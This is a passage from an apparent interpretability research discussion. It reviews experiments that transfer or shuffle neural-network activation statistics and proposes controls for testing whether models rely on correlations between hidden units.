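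*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) gives images of one class the statistics of another and checks whether the network classifies them as the other class. One version transfers the means and covariances of all the pixels, and another transfers each pixel's distribution separately. Neither version changes only the correlations, but one could combine them to do this by transferring the covariances and then restoring each pixel's original distribution. One could also apply this procedure to a hidden layer.

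*Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019) shuffles the activations of one channel in a convolutional network across all the input images and measures the loss of accuracy. This preserves the channel's overall distribution but breaks its link with the class, so it removes the channel's own information about the class along with its correlations with other channels. Shuffling only among images of the same class would avoid this. The study also shuffles positions within one channel of a single image, which keeps the channel's average and spread for that image but destroys its spatial pattern as well as its relation to other channels.

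None of these studies changes the correlations between hidden units while preserving each unit's distribution within a class. That experiment would need further controls, because shuffling can create combinations of activations that the network never normally produces, and later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the property. Antverg and Belinkov's measure of success suggests checking whether the intervention changes the chosen property and leaves others alone. For example, shuffling among singular subjects is more informative if it makes the model choose a plural verb than if it makes the model produce nonsense.

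Where the researcher intervenes also matters. Shuffling the hidden neurons of one MLP leaves the residual stream's copy of the information intact, so a small effect wouldn't show that the model doesn't use correlations in general. Shuffling the whole residual stream at one layer disrupts that copy too, but the result depends on the choice of axes, so the researcher should repeat the experiment after randomly rotating them.
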